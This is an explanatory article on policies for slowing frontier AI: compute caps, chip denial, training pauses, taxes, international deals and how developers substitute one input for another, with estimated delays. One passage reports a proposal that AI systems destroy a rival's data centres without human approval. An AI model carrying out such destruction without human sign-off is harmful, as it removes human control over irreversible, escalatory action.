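The table shows the main results as delays. The compute figures come from Whitfill and colleagues, the AI Futures Project, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* and simple arithmetic on ChinaTalk's estimates, and the pause figure comes from Gan's model. The figure for the tenfold cut assumes a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months, and the figure for the covert project assumes that legal developers were one year from superintelligence.

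| Input withheld | From whom | What arrives later | Delay | What the delay depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of compute growth, from about 2028 | Everyone | AI that can do month-long tasks | 4 years | How fast AI would have advanced otherwise |
| All new compute, from 2027 | Everyone | Automated Coder | 9 years | Starting date |
| 90% of research compute | Everyone | End of the takeoff | 7.5 years | How quickly ideas get harder to find |
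| Data centres and chip factories, by attack | One country | Superintelligence | 1–5 years | Timing, and whether the country rebuilds |
| Chips rented abroad | China | A given capability | 2.5–7 months | Reach of the rule |
| Hosted models | Foreign customers | Use of a given capability | 3–7 months | Lag of open models |
| New open weights, for 21 months | Everyone | Public copies of a given capability | Up to 18 months | Whether every developer complies |
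| Half of all training text | Everyone | General capability | Unknown, probably short | Value of repeated text |
| All but 500,000 chips | A covert project | Superintelligence | Almost 60 years | How many methods leak |
| Capability research, for 12 months | The leading country | End of its takeoff | 5 months | Growth of compute during the pause |

The table leaves out the filtering of dangerous text, which does not delay general capability.

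The size of the delay from a limit on everyone depends mostly on how AI research works, which nobody has measured well. It depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which governments cannot change. If the limit applies only to one country or group, the delay depends more on law and enforcement, which governments can change, for example by extending a rule to cover more rented chips.

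The result also depends on what the covert project is compared with. The delay of almost 60 years comes from comparing it with all legal research combined. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* instead compares it with the leading companies before the deal, which had about 30 times as much compute as the project. With that comparison, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 14-fold.

### Splitting the tenfold cut

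A developer that loses 90% of its research compute loses both training compute and research effort (experiments and AI researchers). *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* assumes the developer cuts everything in proportion, and estimates only the combined effect. The split below uses the same reasoning to separate the two losses, but it is simple arithmetic, not a published result.

Let $t$ be the factor by which training compute falls and $r$ the factor by which compute for research falls. The slowdown factor is then

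$$N = t^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)} \times r^{\,\lambda/(1+\beta)}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Setting both $t$ and $r$ to 10 gives the original formula, and setting one of them to 1 gives the effect of cutting only the other.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Only training cut tenfold | Only research cut tenfold | Both |
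|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.63 | 0.66 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

In the first row, cutting research effort by a factor of 2.5 has surprisingly little effect. The developer keeps all its training compute, so it reaches each level of capability with less efficient software. Improvements to that software are about 1.8 times easier to find, which makes up for most of the lost effort.

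Cutting training compute slows progress more than cutting research does if $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$, and less if it is smaller. Since $\lambda/\beta$ is also the long-run growth of software efficiency relative to compute, a cap on training is the stronger measure if software efficiency grows more slowly than compute, and the weaker one if it grows faster. With the ratio of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use, the two caps are almost equally effective.

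All of these figures assume a steady state, in which compute stays constant after the cut and capability grows at the same rate as software efficiency. This takes time to develop. A tenfold cut in training compute slows progress tenfold on the first day. A cut in research changes nothing on the first day, because the developer can keep training with the methods it already has. If training compute stays constant, the pace of progress $p$ changes according to

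$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(s - p)$$

where $s$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $t$ is now time. If software efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the pace takes about 21 months to climb from a tenth of its old level to half. At tenfold a year, roughly today's rate according to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, it takes 11 months. A short cap on training is therefore stronger than the table suggests, and a short cap on research is weaker.

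The two cuts are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. felipecalerof notes that models that reason step by step would not have worked at GPT-2's scale, however much compute researchers had for experiments. A cap on training runs would therefore also block some research. The AI Futures Project lists the size of this effect as an open question.

### Should an agreement limit methods or chips?

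Supporters of an international slowdown disagree about which input to hold back. Plan A mainly restricts methods, because they leak more easily than chips. One Plan A author estimates that if research is public, covert projects could use about 67 per cent of the progress from better methods, but only 10 per cent of that from larger training runs. If each accounted for half of all progress, covert projects could use about 38 per cent of the total.

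In Forethought's post on dry tinder, Davidson objects that the extra chips become dangerous if the deal fails. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also start using methods that researchers had published but governments had banned.

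The exact speeds are very uncertain. The 3.5-to-8 interval for a tenfold change in compute implies a takeoff 12 to 64 times as fast in 2033 and roughly 150 to 4,000 times as fast in 2040. The 2040 range also assumes that a formula for tenfold changes holds for a 10,000-fold change. A reader of Forethought's post points out that some research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't finish it sooner, so developers could hardly fit a year of progress into a day.

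How much danger extra chips add depends on the risk without a deal. Davidson accepts that if a takeoff is already 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, making it faster adds little danger. But if the risk is 10 per cent because a shortage of compute would prevent a fast takeoff, the extra chips could create a new danger.

Plan A would make the build-up reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that would let each country destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada.

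Davidson doubts that either country would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could race with all of them intact. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction it would have only a tenth as much, because the chips that countries hold in reserve reflect the balance before the deal. Each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the other could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests letting AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

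He leans towards the reverse policy, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. This makes safety harder in one way, because developers with fewer chips are less able to use safe but inefficient designs. But the policy is easier to undo, because governments could add chips later, whereas removing chips they had already built would mean destroying valuable property.

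The AI Futures Project agrees that someone should work out a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, and says this version would be easier to enforce. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it adds that accumulated compute matters less when one country slows down alone, because the slowdown would last only about a year.

The choice between limiting chips and limiting methods depends partly on how the deal is most likely to fail. One Plan A author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent, and the chance that a covert project overtakes it or forces governments to respond at about 20 per cent. Limiting chips reduces the harm from a breakdown, and limiting methods reduces the harm from a covert project. These estimates therefore favour limiting chips, unless a successful covert project would be much worse than a return to racing.

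### Caps, taxes and moratoriums

A government that wants to slow AI also has to choose a legal instrument. felipecalerof compared several in an essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026.

| Instrument | What it slows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each company's research compute | Training and the search for methods | Companies can relabel research or split into several firms |
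| Six-month pause on large training runs | The strongest new models | It may end before extra time is useful |
| Tax on all AI output (a token tax) | Use of AI | It treats weak and dangerous models alike |
| Moratorium on data centres | Research, training and use | It also harms customers and narrow scientific tools |
| Tax on the output of the strongest models | Loss of jobs to AI | Companies can switch to open-weight models |

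felipecalerof recommends combining a cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. A cap suits dangers that appear suddenly at some level of capability, because it limits the quantity directly. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as disruption to society, and lets the most valuable work continue. Its effect weakens over time, though, because companies will pay more for compute as AI becomes more profitable. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

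Regulators could estimate a company's research compute by subtracting the compute it uses to serve customers from its total. A company might report research as serving customers, so felipecalerof adds a separate cap on training runs, which are harder to disguise. A cap on each company would restrain only the largest, and smaller ones would catch up.

The AI Futures Project would instead regulate how companies divide their compute. In its example, they must use 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving their models. The project assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on improving models would. A developer that used to spend half its compute on capability research would therefore have the equivalent of 10 per cent, a fivefold cut. With the first row's exponents, the formula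 gives a 3.5-fold slowdown.

Another of its proposals withholds AI research labour by allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the project's model, progress under this rule is faster at first than under the compute shares, but slower once AI is more capable. The rule has more effect if AI is speeding up research quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt a fast takeoff may therefore find the rule easier to accept.

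### When developers replace one input with another

A developer that loses one input will try to use more of another, which can cancel much of a restriction's effect. Suppose a developer spends 10 units of compute on its final training run and 90 on experiments and AI researchers. A rule cuts the 90 to 9 but does not limit training, so the developer adds the other 81 to its training run. In the steady-state formula, the result depends on the exponents:

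- With $\lambda$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 0.3, the next milestone takes about 20 per cent longer.
- With 0.63 and 0.66, it takes about as long as before.
- With 0.4 and 1.7, it arrives almost three times as fast.

The last result is hard to believe, because developers would already be training much larger models if doing so helped that much. Either 1.7 is too high, or the formula leaves out an important cost of large runs, such as serving larger models to customers. Still, the example supports felipecalerof's argument for capping training runs as well as research.

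Developers can also replace compute with data. Under the AI Futures Project's rule on compute shares, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, which would count as serving a customer, and then buy back the results. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Developers with spare chips can also replace data with compute by rewriting scarce text.

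Because of such replacements, the effects of separate restrictions do not simply add up. Suppose a country gets 60 per cent of its compute from its own legal supply, 30 per cent from rentals and 10 per cent from smuggling, and that its compute doubles every year.

| Restriction | Response | Compute lost | Delay in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rentals | Smuggling replaces half | 15% | 2.8 months |
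| Stop smuggling | Rentals replace all of it | None | None |
| Stop both | No replacement | 40% | 8.8 months |

The rule against smuggling adds six months when combined with the rule on rentals, though it looks useless when judged separately, because smuggled and rented chips can replace each other. So can open weights and hosted models.

Restrictions can also overlap. An American ban on H200s in 2026 would have stopped mostly the same chips as China's import limits, so adding the two effects would count those chips twice.

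Slowdowns multiply even without replacement or overlap. With the exponents in the first row of the split, cutting only training would delay the end of a one-year takeoff by 39 months, and cutting only research would delay it by 5. Cutting both would delay it by 60 months, 16 more than the two separate delays added together.

### What a full sensitivity analysis would vary

A sensitivity analysis tests how much a model's result changes when its assumptions change. For a restriction on AI, it would have to vary the pace of progress without the restriction, the research parameters, when the restriction starts and ends, how widely it applies, and how developers and rival countries respond.

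Some published models vary many assumptions together. The estimate for a tenfold cut comes from running the AI Futures Project's model many times with parameters drawn from probability distributions. Forethought does the same for a software-only takeoff without a restriction, drawing the total room for efficiency gains from a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. ChinaTalk reports how much of the spread in its results comes from the reach of the rental rule. Gan mostly changes one assumption at a time, which makes each effect easy to see but can miss the effects of changing several together.

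The values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ should also fit the measured pace of software progress when taken together. Drawing them independently can produce pairs that don't, such as $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1.7$. A modeller could discard such pairs, or give them less weight, and then apply every restriction to the same set of draws. This would show how often a cap on training beats a cap on research. A separate range of results for each cap can't show that, because the ranges may overlap even if one cap is better in nearly every draw.

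None of these models includes all four inputs (chips, text, weights and access), so none can show how a developer would replace one with another. For compute, the most useful missing figure is still the current rate of software progress.
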